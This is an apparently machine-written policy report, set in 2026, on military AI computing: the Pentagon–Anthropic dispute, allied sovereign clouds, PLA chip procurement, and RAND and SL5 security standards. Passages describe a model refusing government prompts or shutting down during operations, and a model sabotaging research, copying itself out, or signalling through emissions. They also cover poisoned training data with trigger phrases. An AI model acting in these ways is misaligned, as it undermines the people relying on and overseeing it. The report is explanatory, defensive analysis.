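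Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others that relied on them. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, saying he thought they were "very close".

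The Pentagon's best argument is that a model could pass its tests and still refuse an unusual order during an operation, even if it has no hidden off switch. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and nobody can reliably find every refusal by inspecting the weights. Government users had already met refusals more than once, according to the appeals court in Washington. In one case in 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped to fix the problem. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Few commanders would accept that in a battle. There is also a democratic argument, since voters choose the president who directs the armed forces and have no say in who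 runs Anthropic.

Anthropic argued that it knew where its own model fails. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law hadn't anticipated. The limits on these uses were stated openly in a contract, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them. Amodei also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic's lawyer later told the appeals court that the government could decline to buy the model if it didn't meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

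The Pentagon's fear of unexpected refusals is reasonable, but it applies to every developer's models. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. It argued instead that the company couldn't be trusted, because Anthropic might secretly train its moral judgements into a model before delivery. That is possible, and testing couldn't rule it out. But Anthropic had stated its limits openly for two years while the Pentagon gave it clearances and praised its work, and this record gives little reason to expect sabotage.

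### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. According to its appeal brief, Anthropic challenged the designation under section 3252 of Title 10 in California and the one under section 4713 of Title 41 in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Anthropic, 2026).

On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of the claims in its California case. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public statements, and had denied it a fair process. The law Hegseth used defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. A Lawfare analysis traces the law to an incident in which a foreign intelligence service used a USB drive to get malware into classified networks.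 Lin found that Anthropic didn't fit the definition and that nothing in the record showed the Pentagon had considered milder measures. She struck down the designation and blocked both Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude's continued use in its systems as a security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because of the company's views on regulating AI. The majority also took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect" of an overly constrained model shutting down and causing a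 military operation to fail (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

The judges disagreed about the government's motive and about how much deference it deserves in wartime. Both rulings can still stand because they concern different legal powers. Together they let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them, while the wider bans remain blocked. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority in the Washington ruling relied on a dictionary for key terms when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

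Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear its case, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Former CIA director Leon Panetta was among those who supported the request. In three major cases since 2018, the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it will probably agree to rehear this one.

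### The rule against switching a model off

While both cases were under way, Trump issued NSPM-11, which bars suppliers from disabling or degrading military AI. It also directs agencies to deny companies any power to "prevent use of" such a system, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. If the evidence in California is right, the developer already lacks these powers on an isolated network. The rule probably matters more where a company hosts the model itself, and for the cloud providers that run the machines.

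It is less clear whether a contractual limit on use counts as a power to "prevent use". An agency could decide that it does and object to limits like Anthropic's, or it could apply the phrase only to technical controls and leave usage limits to Hegseth's "any lawful use" clause. The difference matters because the memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with repeat offenders, and the order also covers subcontractors. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year for essential work, but must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days.

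By 10 September 2026 the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work from Anthropic to other suppliers, Michael told reporters, and he expected to finish that month. The work on Maven had moved months earlier. In March the Pentagon's chief information officer had allowed 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, so the move slightly missed the 1 September deadline. Vincent also quotes Michael as saying that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. Michael led the failed talks, so his view of the replacements isn't neutral. But the speed of the change suggests that the Pentagon could manage without any one developer.

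### Dependence on suppliers

The government would find it much harder to do without all of the developers. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, which also includes an essay by former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, argues that the government is a large customer for a technology it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". Cloud companies own most of the computing, and a few developers make the best models. A rule against switching off a delivered model leaves much of this dependence in place, because a developer can still decline to sell the next one. The old copy would keep working but fall steadily behind what rivals could buy or download.

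The administration's main remedy is to use several suppliers. Michael said that, whatever the merits of the dispute, relying on a single model was a mistake because the leading developer changes so often. With several approved models on a network, an agency can switch when one refuses a task, falls behind or becomes unavailable. But each model needs its own testing and some redesign of the software around it. Suppliers may also share a weakness, for example if their models all run in the same company's cloud. Excluding a leading developer also works against the policy of using several suppliers. Horowitz asks how the United States benefits from losing such a company's talent and technology. Parts of the government seem to share his doubt. In April, after the designation, news reports cited by the California court described the National Security Agency and NASA deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic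 model.

Holding a model's weights in government facilities would protect agencies if the supplier went bankrupt or broke off relations. Agencies would need the legal right to keep running the model, and ideally to retrain it, and staff who could do so. In NSPM-11, Trump ordered the defence and intelligence agencies to start sharing AI models and data across their separate networks. Sharing could spread the cost of keeping a model, but it would give spies more places to steal its weights.

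The memorandum also lets agencies develop their own models, but only where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. The Pentagon has tried this on a small scale, but commercial models on GenAI.mil have largely replaced the laboratory-built ones. The government doesn't have the computing power or staff to build a model that rivals the best commercial ones. Adapting an open-weight model is more realistic, and the memorandum encourages agencies to adapt open-source technology. No supplier could recall an open-weight model, but the government would still depend on someone else to train the next version.

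These remedies leave open who decides what the military may lawfully do with a model. Nguyen wants Congress to write the limits into law, particularly the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance, so that they don't depend on the executive's interpretation of the law. The privacy group EPIC objects that Trump's memorandum gives agencies little guidance on protecting rights and replaced a Biden-era framework that prohibited certain uses. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) also criticises a reference to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", since those protections cover noncitizens in the United States too.

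## How other governments secure computing for defence

America's allies want much the same secure computing, but they depend heavily on American companies, which design the leading accelerators and run the largest clouds. Governments that worry about this dependence ask for "sovereign" computing. In RUSI's *Ukraine-NATO training and analysis team gets classified, AI-enabled Google Cloud* (2025), an expert from the British defence think tank finds "little consensus" across NATO on what counts as a sovereign cloud, and blames this for slow purchases and fragmented spending. At a minimum, the term means the data stay in the country and under national control. A stricter buyer would also ask who owns and operates the machines, who designed the chips and software, and whose laws can reach the data or the supplier.

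| Programme | Site and operator | Foreign technology | Announced cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Asgard | Military site near Paris; the defence ministry runs it | American design and Nvidia chips | Unclear | Running since September 2025 |
| Germany, pCloudBw | The armed forces' own data centres; a federal company sets it up | Google cloud | Unclear | Due by the end of 2027 |
| NATO, for a centre in Poland | NATO territory; a managed service | Google cloud and Gemini models | "Multi-million-dollar" | Contract announced November 2025 |
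| UK, Ministry of Defence cloud | UK territory; a Google team in the UK manages the technology | Google cloud and AI tools | £400 million | Contract announced September 2025 |
| Australia, Top Secret Cloud | Three secret sites in Australia; Amazon builds and runs it | Amazon cloud | At least A$2 billion over ten years | Announced July 2024; still in development at last report |

### France's own supercomputer

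France has kept the most control over its defence computing. In October 2024 the French Ministry of the Armed Forces hired Hewlett Packard Enterprise, an American computer maker, and Orange, a French telecoms company, to install a classified AI supercomputer at Mont-Valérien, outside Paris. The supercomputer, Asgard, opened in September 2025, and the ministry runs it with its AI agency, AMIAD, according to OECD's *France Inaugurates Europe's Most Powerful Military AI Supercomputer* (2025).

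Asgard is meant for training and specialising models as well as running them. Army Recognition's *U.S. faces competition in military AI race from French Asgard* explains that France wanted to train on its own premises because some of the data can't leave a secure site. Before Asgard was built, AMIAD's head, Bertrand Rondepierre, told the French Ministry of the Armed Forces in an interview that France had no machine powerful enough to process large amounts of classified data. France already had a classified defence computing centre, which the CEA, its atomic energy commission, opened with partners in 2022. But its machine has 768 general-purpose processors, which suit simulations much better than AI training. The French firm Bull built the machine using processors from the American company AMD.

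Asgard has the same weakness. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, found that France fully controls Asgard's operation, but that the design is American and the accelerators come from Nvidia. France can therefore decide who uses Asgard and for what, but would need American cooperation to replace it with an equally good system.

### Google's isolated clouds

Germany, Britain and NATO have all chosen the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud. *Google Cloud Secures Sovereign Cloud Contract with NATO* (Oladimeji, 2025) describes how Google's hardware goes into a data centre the customer chooses. The software that manages the system also runs on site. According to Google Cloud's *Dokumentation zu Google Distributed Cloud mit Air Gap*, the system never needs a connection to Google, and either the customer or a trusted partner can operate it.

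Google has its smallest role in the German arrangement. BWI, a company wholly owned by the federal government, will set up two physically separate clouds in the data centres of the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces. One reason for having two is to handle both open and protected data, according to heise online's *Bundeswehr relies on Google Cloud*. Techzine's *Google to provide air-gapped Distributed Cloud to German Bundeswehr* gives the end of 2027 as the target for both.

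Britain will rely more on Google's staff. Horton (2025), in *MOD awards Google Cloud £400 million cloud contract*, reports that the company will hire a dedicated team in the UK to manage the technology. The Ministry of Defence's data are to stay on British territory under the ministry's direct control, and Google Cloud (2025) says the platform will give the ministry access to the company's AI tools. The £400 million covers the whole cloud contract, so it is a poor guide to how much AI computing Britain is buying. TechRound reports that British and American forces will use the system to share intelligence, so Britain isn't trying to cut itself off from the United States.

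NATO's communications agency signed a narrower contract, buying Google's cloud only for the Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre in Bydgoszcz, Poland, where NATO and Ukraine study the lessons of Russia's war. Google Cloud (2025) gives the price only as "multi-million-dollar". Breaking Defense reports that the system will handle classified work and includes Google's Gemini models. A separate classified cloud for the whole alliance was still in preparation in November 2025.

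### Australia's Amazon-run cloud

Australia has handed more of the work to its supplier. Amazon will build and run the Top Secret Cloud, according to *Australian government signs AWS to deliver $2bn top-secret cloud* (Crozier, 2024). The customer is the Australian Signals Directorate, which intercepts foreign communications and defends government networks. The country's ten intelligence agencies and its defence department will use the cloud, and the Office of National Intelligence's *Australian Government Announces Top Secret Cloud* describes faster information sharing between them as a main purpose. The directorate plans to use AI to analyse intercepts and reports. Defence Minister Richard Marles said the cloud would help Australian forces work with American ones.

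While Amazon was still developing the cloud, the directorate signed a separate A$70 million contract for the company's public cloud, iTnews' *ASD signs $70 million AWS cloud contract* reports. In December 2025 the Australian Department of Defence (2025) signed a standing offer with Google for an isolated cloud, which sets terms for future orders but doesn't show how much the department will buy. Having two suppliers makes Australia less exposed to the failure of either company, but both are American.

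### What isolation protects

An air gap protects against a supplier that wants to read the data. If Google has no link to a German military cloud, its engineers in California can't see the data, and hidden code in the software can't send it to them over a network. An air gap gives similar protection against foreign courts. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can require a US company to hand over data that it controls, even if the data are stored abroad, but Google would not hold the German data. The protection is less clear where the supplier's own employees run the machines, as in Australia, because it depends on which data those employees can reach, who holds the encryption keys, and whether local law forbids them to comply with an American order.

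Isolation does much less to secure the supply of hardware and software. Accelerators fail and need replacing, and the software needs regular security fixes. T-Systems staff in Germany manage the updates for a German civil-service version of the Google product, according to Pipeline, a telecoms trade magazine. This keeps Google's employees away from the machines, but Google still writes the code. T-Systems can test an update before installing it, though no operator could check every line. A faulty or malicious update could therefore still stop an isolated system from working, even if it couldn't leak anything.

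US law can quickly interrupt the supply of AI models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that its two newest models were now under export controls, which applied to every location outside the United States and every foreign person inside it. Fudan University recounts that Anthropic responded by disabling the models worldwide, and Lawfare reported in October that the company restored them on 1 July. A ministry in another country that used the models over the internet would have lost access immediately. A ministry with a copy on its own isolated machines could have kept running it, though the same controls might have made it illegal for Anthropic to send a new version or help fix a fault.

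The Fudan researchers expect that American allies will have to accept US technical standards, security requirements and information-sharing to get access to the best models. They work at a Chinese university and have reason to stress the drawbacks of relying on Washington, but the June order supports their view. The arrangement may still be good for Britain and Australia, which already depend on the United States for much of their intelligence and many of their weapons, and want systems that work with American ones. If relations broke down, an isolated cloud could keep running for months or years, giving the two countries time to find another supplier.

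### What China's army asks for

China is trying to build military AI while US law cuts off much of its supply of computing hardware. The best public evidence comes from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which advertises many of its purchases on an open website. A procurement notice shows what a unit wanted, and an award usually gives the seller and the price. Neither proves that the equipment arrived or was used. In an October 2025 investigation carried by The Jerusalem Post, Reuters reported that China treats the deployment of these systems as a state secret and that it couldn't establish whether all the products had been built.

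The notices leave little doubt that the PLA wants American accelerators. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) uses more than 3,800 military and government records to trace a network of 374 companies, including shell firms. The chips sometimes came inside servers that sellers described as Chinese. In the same data, The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* counts 540 requests for specific chip models between 2019 and 2025, nearly half of them for Nvidia's A100 and A800. Washington first restricted such chips in 2022, so not every request was an attempt to evade the controls.

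In a May 2025 procurement notice, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s to run models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, according to McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. The larger of the two models has about 70 billion weights, which fill 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two chips are just enough to hold the model. Sixteen would be enough for several copies, or for some retraining. Such purchases are hard to stop because an army can do a lot with an open-weight model and a few suitcases of chips.

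Another way to get computing power is to rent it. In July 2024 a PLA unit asked for 10 million core hours on a supercomputer (one core hour is one processor core working for an hour) and required a supplier that could provide A100s or an older Nvidia chip. Reuters found that Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research and has been on a US blacklist since 2001, paid 874,700 yuan for two Nvidia H200s in October 2026 and had earlier signed two seven-month contracts, at about 441,000 yuan apiece, for access to servers with eight H200s each (AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026)). At that price per chip, eight H200s would have cost about 3.5 million yuan. If each contract covered one server, seven months' rent was roughly an eighth of the cost of buying the chips.

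C4ADS (2026), a research group in Washington, counted at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, in contracts that Chinese universities and research institutes signed over about six months. That is a small quantity compared with the some 40,000 chips that a 100-megawatt data centre could hold. The buyers' military links also don't prove military use. Northwestern, for example, bought its two H200s for its management school. The Pentagon judged in December 2025 that the PLA still relies on smuggling networks alongside domestic chips, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank. That may well be right, but open records can't show how much hardware the PLA has, so any total is an inference.

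### Chinese models in Chinese units

Like the Pentagon, the PLA mostly relies on commercial companies for its models. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* identifies dozens of procurement notices from six months of 2025 that called for tools built on DeepSeek. The website that carries these notices posts about 25,000 a day, so they are a tiny share of PLA purchasing. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that Reuters saw the research early and could not verify all the tenders.

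McFaul and Bresnick describe one request for a system that would use DeepSeek to translate, summarise and analyse flight paths, and another for a network for practising cyberattacks with the help of such models. The requests show interest in both uses, but not how well either works. The evidence on foreign models is weaker. Recorded Future (2025), a threat-intelligence company, judged it "very likely" that the PLA uses models from Meta and OpenAI as well as Chinese ones, but this is an analyst's estimate rather than a record of a purchase.

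Private firms won most of the DeepSeek contracts that Jamestown found. One of the biggest winners, Shanxi 100 Trust, sells servers based mainly on chips from Huawei, China's leading maker of accelerators. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* likewise found that nearly three-quarters of 338 suppliers of AI to the PLA reported no state ownership.

Chinese military academics disagree about how useful DeepSeek is. Some PLA researchers say it needs less computing power, so advanced reasoning can run on less capable Chinese chips. One Chinese paper puts DeepSeek's size at about an eighth of GPT-4's, though OpenAI has never published the size of GPT-4. But experts at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy consider DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small drones, and warn that another DeepSeek model, V3, reasons less deeply and sometimes assigns targets too aggressively.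 Evaluators at defence institutes also complain that response times are inconsistent and that tests are too small to support firm conclusions. China's defence ministry did not answer Reuters' questions about military uses of AI.

### What the chip controls have done

Costello concludes that the controls caused friction and shortages but didn't stop the PLA from getting American chips. The controls seem to have had a larger effect on China as a whole. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to study the security risks of trade with China, called the gap in computing power "substantial, largely due to U.S. export controls". Stan (2026), in *US commission says China’s military is seeking Nvidia’s most advanced chips*, reports that Chinese firms have also used Nvidia chips remotely, in data centres in countries such as Malaysia. The Commerce Department issued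 rules against this in November 2026.

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until that month, argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk and doesn't need them. He had sales to protect, but he was partly right, since McFaul and Bresnick found that many notices require domestic technology. They also found hundreds in which units asked for advanced American hardware, so at least some accept the risk.

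The stronger argument for chip controls is that slowing China's commercial laboratories should also slow the PLA, even if every PLA unit can find the few chips it needs to run a model. These laboratories produce China's best models, which the PLA then adopts, and several of them trained on American-designed chips. The argument is plausible, but the delay can't be measured from the notices. Chinese developers also have ways to make up for scarce chips. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, a method that chip controls don't directly prevent.

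### What secrecy hides

Outsiders cannot rank these governments by military computing power. France calls Asgard the most powerful classified AI supercomputer in Europe, but the claim is hard to check because other countries may not disclose their classified machines. Australia keeps even the locations of its three data centres secret, Tech Monitor reports. The prices cannot be compared directly either, because A$2 billion buys a decade of a complete cloud service, while £400 million buys a different service for different users. Neither price shows how many accelerators the customer gets or which models they run.

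Public records of military computing purchases are probably least complete for China. Its most sensitive purchases are unlikely to appear on a public website, and PLA units have had more reason to omit details from their procurement notices since American researchers began publishing what they find in them. If Nvidia's name appeared less often in the notices, that could mean that export controls were working, that Huawei's chips had improved, or just that buyers had become more careful about what they disclosed.

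## Protecting a data centre from state attackers

A state that attacks an AI data centre may want to steal the model's weights or the research behind it, secretly change how the model behaves, or shut down the service. These aims call for different defences, some of which conflict. Encryption makes the weights harder to copy but doesn't protect against a missile strike. Keeping spare copies of the model helps the service recover from a strike, but it also makes theft easier.

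Most published work deals with theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 ways to steal weights, from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, planted job applicants and armed break-ins. Attackers have used the vast majority of them. RAND focused on weights because they combine everything expensive about a model, including the computing, data and improvements in method.

Research ideas are harder to guard because they are spread across source code, messages and people's heads. A spy can pick up some of them in a brief conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same approach to these ideas and identifies 44 ways they could leak.

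Tampering may be the worst outcome for an army. An attacker who alters a model's training data or weights could make it fail in situations the attacker chooses. Because the model would work normally the rest of the time, the army would keep relying on it.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their skill, money, staff and existing access, then defined a security level to match each class. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 who worked at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists.

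| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Ordinary commercial security, such as multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate-effort or untargeted attacks | Industry best practice throughout; weights only on servers, never on staff devices |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Fewer people with access to the weights, through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of defence |
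| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations, which the top states can run more than 100 times a year | Hardware limits on outgoing data; encryption of weights during use; four independent layers |
| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network for stored weights; protection equivalent to that for Top Secret intelligence; eight independent layers |

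RAND claimed less for its highest security level, SL5, than for the four below it. It defined Levels 1 to 4 as systems that can "likely" stop the type of attacker each level is meant for, but SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations. In 2024 it judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security agencies.

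The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Outsiders can't easily settle this because most of the evidence is secret. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The levels therefore reflect expert judgement, and nobody has measured how often a system at each level stops the attackers it is designed to stop. RAND also didn't intend the levels as a certification scheme, so a claim to "meet SL3" means little unless the reader knows who checked it.

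### The SL5 draft standard

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) tried to turn the top level, SL5, into requirements an engineer could build to. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, whose technical side includes about 100 specialists from AI companies, government and data centre operators. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1, from March 2026, therefore covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

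The draft is a supplement to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. It is designed for defence against an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion and with access that a state has built up over decades. It is mainly concerned with a company whose models are close to automating AI research, though an intelligence agency's data centre could attract the same attackers. The work is divided into network, physical, machine, personnel and supply chain streams.

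### Weight enclaves and slow links

The main network measure is isolation in two stages. The whole SL5 network has no connection to outside networks. Within it, the machines that handle weights sit in "weight enclaves", which are smaller isolated networks, each in a single facility. Staff computers and most experiments stay outside the enclaves. Accelerators inside an enclave answer requests sent from outside it, and only the answers leave. Machines in the enclaves run only code that staff have tested and digitally signed.

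Hardware at the edge of the enclave also caps the rate at which data can leave. The cap is a last defence against a thief who has already got past everything else. Its effect on a model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is easy to calculate:

1. One trillion bytes × 8 bits per byte = 8 trillion bits.
2. At 10 gigabits a second, a fast link in a data centre, copying takes 8 trillion ÷ 10 billion = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.
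3. At 1 megabit a second, it takes 8 trillion ÷ 1 million = 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

As long as the cap works, no thief, however skilled, could send that file over that link in less than 93 days. That may not be long enough, because RAND notes that most advanced hacking campaigns last for years before anyone discovers them. The defenders would need either much better detection or a lower cap. At 100 kilobits a second, the copy would take about two and a half years.

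A thief might also send less data. Engineers can often store a model at half a byte per weight with little loss of quality, which would cut the time to 46 days. If ten enclaves held the same model, a thief inside all of them could take a tenth from each and finish in about nine days. The cap would not stop someone from walking out with a portable drive. Nor would it prevent the theft of research, since a one-megabyte document describing a new training method would cross the slow link in eight seconds.

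The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about such caps. Some thought them an extremely useful defence that would barely affect legitimate work, and others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The number of users probably explains part of the disagreement. If a token, the unit of text a model produces, takes up 32 bits and each user receives 50 tokens a second, a 1-megabit-per-second link could serve about 600 people at once. That might suit an intelligence unit, but it is probably too little for GenAI.mil, which has half a million daily users.

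Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the model is much larger than the outputs people need from it, and they have not yet proposed specific limits. Their draft also puts two encryption devices from different manufacturers on each link between sites, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic, but they do not know whether this would keep out a state over long distances.

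### Buildings that leak no signals

Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals and draws power in patterns that can reveal what it is processing. A well-equipped spy can pick these up without entering the building. The draft therefore puts the SL5 network inside "Red Zones", windowless rooms built to many of the same rules as a SCIF, with radio shielding and a filtered power supply. Visitors and staff enter through a pair of interlocking doors, one person at a time, and nobody may bring in a wireless device.

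Racks inside the weight enclaves get their own shielding, which must reduce the power of signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion, across a wide range of frequencies. This is partly because an advanced AI model could deliberately vary a machine's emissions to send messages out.

Thiergart and colleagues haven't decided whether the racks need shielding that strong, or whether an enclave should occupy a rack, a room or a whole building. They also ask whether having a company's own security chief certify the building, as the draft proposes, provides any meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. A government site has an advantage here because outside officials already accredit its secure rooms.

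### Encryption inside the chip

Encryption usually protects data while it is stored or being transmitted. However, an accelerator has to decrypt a model's weights to calculate with them. On an ordinary server, an intruder who controls the main processor may then be able to read the weights from memory.

The draft would prevent this by denying the server access to the unencrypted weights. The weights arrive encrypted, and the accelerator blocks the server's access to the relevant memory before decrypting them. It encrypts the data again before giving the server access, and also encrypts its traffic with neighbouring accelerators. This general approach is called confidential computing. RAND's experts overwhelmingly considered it the right next step for protecting weights, though it wasn't ready for everyday use in 2024.

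Chips on sale in early 2026 still fell short. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depend on the main processor for some of this protection, and vendors generally don't claim that their commercial products resist physical attacks on the chip. An intruder could also combine several approved operations, each harmless alone, to leak data. Thiergart and colleagues see two promising ways to prevent this, but neither is standard practice. Chipmakers need years to add security features, so a government that wants them in a 2029 data centre has to request them before the chip's design is finished.

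### Vetting and the two-person rule

A spy service can try to bribe an employee, blackmail one, or get its own agent hired. The draft sorts all jobs into five sensitivity levels, with deeper checks and closer monitoring as sensitivity rises. Only people at the top level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and at least two of them must be present. Two people, including at least one from the top level, must approve any operation on the weights. A spy service would usually have to recruit both of them, or recruit one and deceive the other.

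A company can't investigate its staff as a government can. Applicants would fill in a private version of the questionnaire for US security clearances, and the company would interview referees for the most sensitive jobs, but it couldn't consult secret intelligence files. Privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may also limit how closely it can monitor employees. Thiergart and colleagues suspect that companies will need government help. Even government help wouldn't guarantee security, since RAND includes US intelligence agencies among the organisations that spent heavily on security and still suffered severe breaches.

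### Parts and training data

An attacker could alter a chip in the factory, before it reaches the data centre. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a back door inserted during manufacturing could bypass every other protection. Their draft recommends lists of approved suppliers, checks for counterfeits, and physical inspection that can include X-rays. Buyers should also test a sample of accelerators to confirm that the security features work. These checks lower the risk, but a small change among billions of transistors is very hard to find. Buyers also can't simply spread their orders among suppliers, because so few companies make leading accelerators.

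The draft treats training data as another supply, because someone could plant text on the internet that teaches a model to misbehave when it meets a particular phrase. All outside data would be held in a separate staging area, where software would screen it and people would review what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues admit that no known detector is good enough against a sophisticated attacker, but they still require the screening, along with research into better methods. An army that runs a company's finished model is also exposed to the effects of any planted text that the company's screening missed.

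The model itself might also act as an insider by sabotaging research or trying to copy itself out of the data centre. Many of the same barriers would help against this, but the first version of the draft includes no measures designed specifically for it.

### What this costs in research

SL5 would slow down the people who build models much more than those who only use them. Researchers couldn't write and run code interactively inside an enclave, because every program would need testing and signing first. This affects safety research too, since studying a model's inner workings requires direct access to its weights. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people authorised to access the weights to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary or impossible. The experts disagreed most about the measures that would reduce productivity most.

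Training across several sites may become impossible. The accelerators in a training run normally exchange updates every few seconds, but the draft forbids direct network links between enclaves at different facilities. Anything too large for the cap on outgoing data must travel on encrypted drives. A courier might deliver a terabyte update in a day, compared with 93 days over the slow link, but even a day is far too slow for ordinary training. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that sites could exchange updates once a day in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, but they call the idea speculative.

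This could be a serious problem for AI companies, because few single sites will have enough power if frontier training comes to need as much as Anthropic expects. An army running a copy of a trained model doesn't have this problem, because the whole model fits in one building. It would mostly face slower updates and higher construction costs.

### Where companies and governments stand

No AI company publicly states which level it has reached. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware, including laptops, though the speaker expected this to become rarer. A company that kept weights there would fail even SL2, which requires keeping them off local devices.

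In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found that organisations were adopting AI faster than they were learning to secure it, and that the gap was widening. They asked more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society to rank possible remedies. A national policy for deterring theft and sabotage came first in importance, confidential computing fourth, and a tamper-proof module for holding model weights eighth. Several of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI companies and could profit from some of the recommendations. They disclose this, and the priorities also match gaps in the SL5 draft.

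Government facilities are harder to judge from outside. They have cleared staff and accredited rooms, which private companies find difficult to match. But protection equivalent to Top Secret is only one item in RAND's SL5 benchmark, and Thiergart and colleagues plan to build their full standard on top of Impact Level 6, the level for Secret data. A cloud approved for Secret data could therefore fall well short of SL5.

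The White House asked for technical standards for high-security AI data centres in its July 2025 Action Plan. It is unclear whether an official standard now exists, and the government may have kept one secret. A private group wrote the SL5 draft, so it isn't an official standard, and nobody has to follow it. When the plan appeared, Bill Anderson-Samways of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argued that the government should fund new research on hardware security and vet everyone involved in building the sites. He also wanted contractors to train and customise military models at these sites, as well as run them there, because an attacker could interfere at any of these stages.

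The White House returned to the subject in NSPM-11, which gave the defence and intelligence agencies until 3 October 2026 to write baseline security practices for AI and methods for testing whether high-security systems meet their requirements. This suggests the agencies had no common baseline in June. White House officials were to review both documents before any publication, so, as with the computing roadmap, the public may not learn whether the agencies met the deadline.

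The same memorandum's security partnerships with companies could address some of the SL5 draft's admitted weaknesses. They can include help with vetting, information about threats, joint exercises in which specialists attack a company's AI systems to find flaws, and research that companies can't undertake alone. The National Security Agency's AI Security Center has a leading role. The partnerships are voluntary, and companies that join don't have to reach a particular security level. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo proposed a more ambitious approach, a national effort to reach SL5.

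### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can learn a great deal from a model without breaking in. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains another model on them. The result imitates the original, often imperfectly, whereas stolen weights give the thief the model itself. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones, but distilling a competitor's model is disputed.

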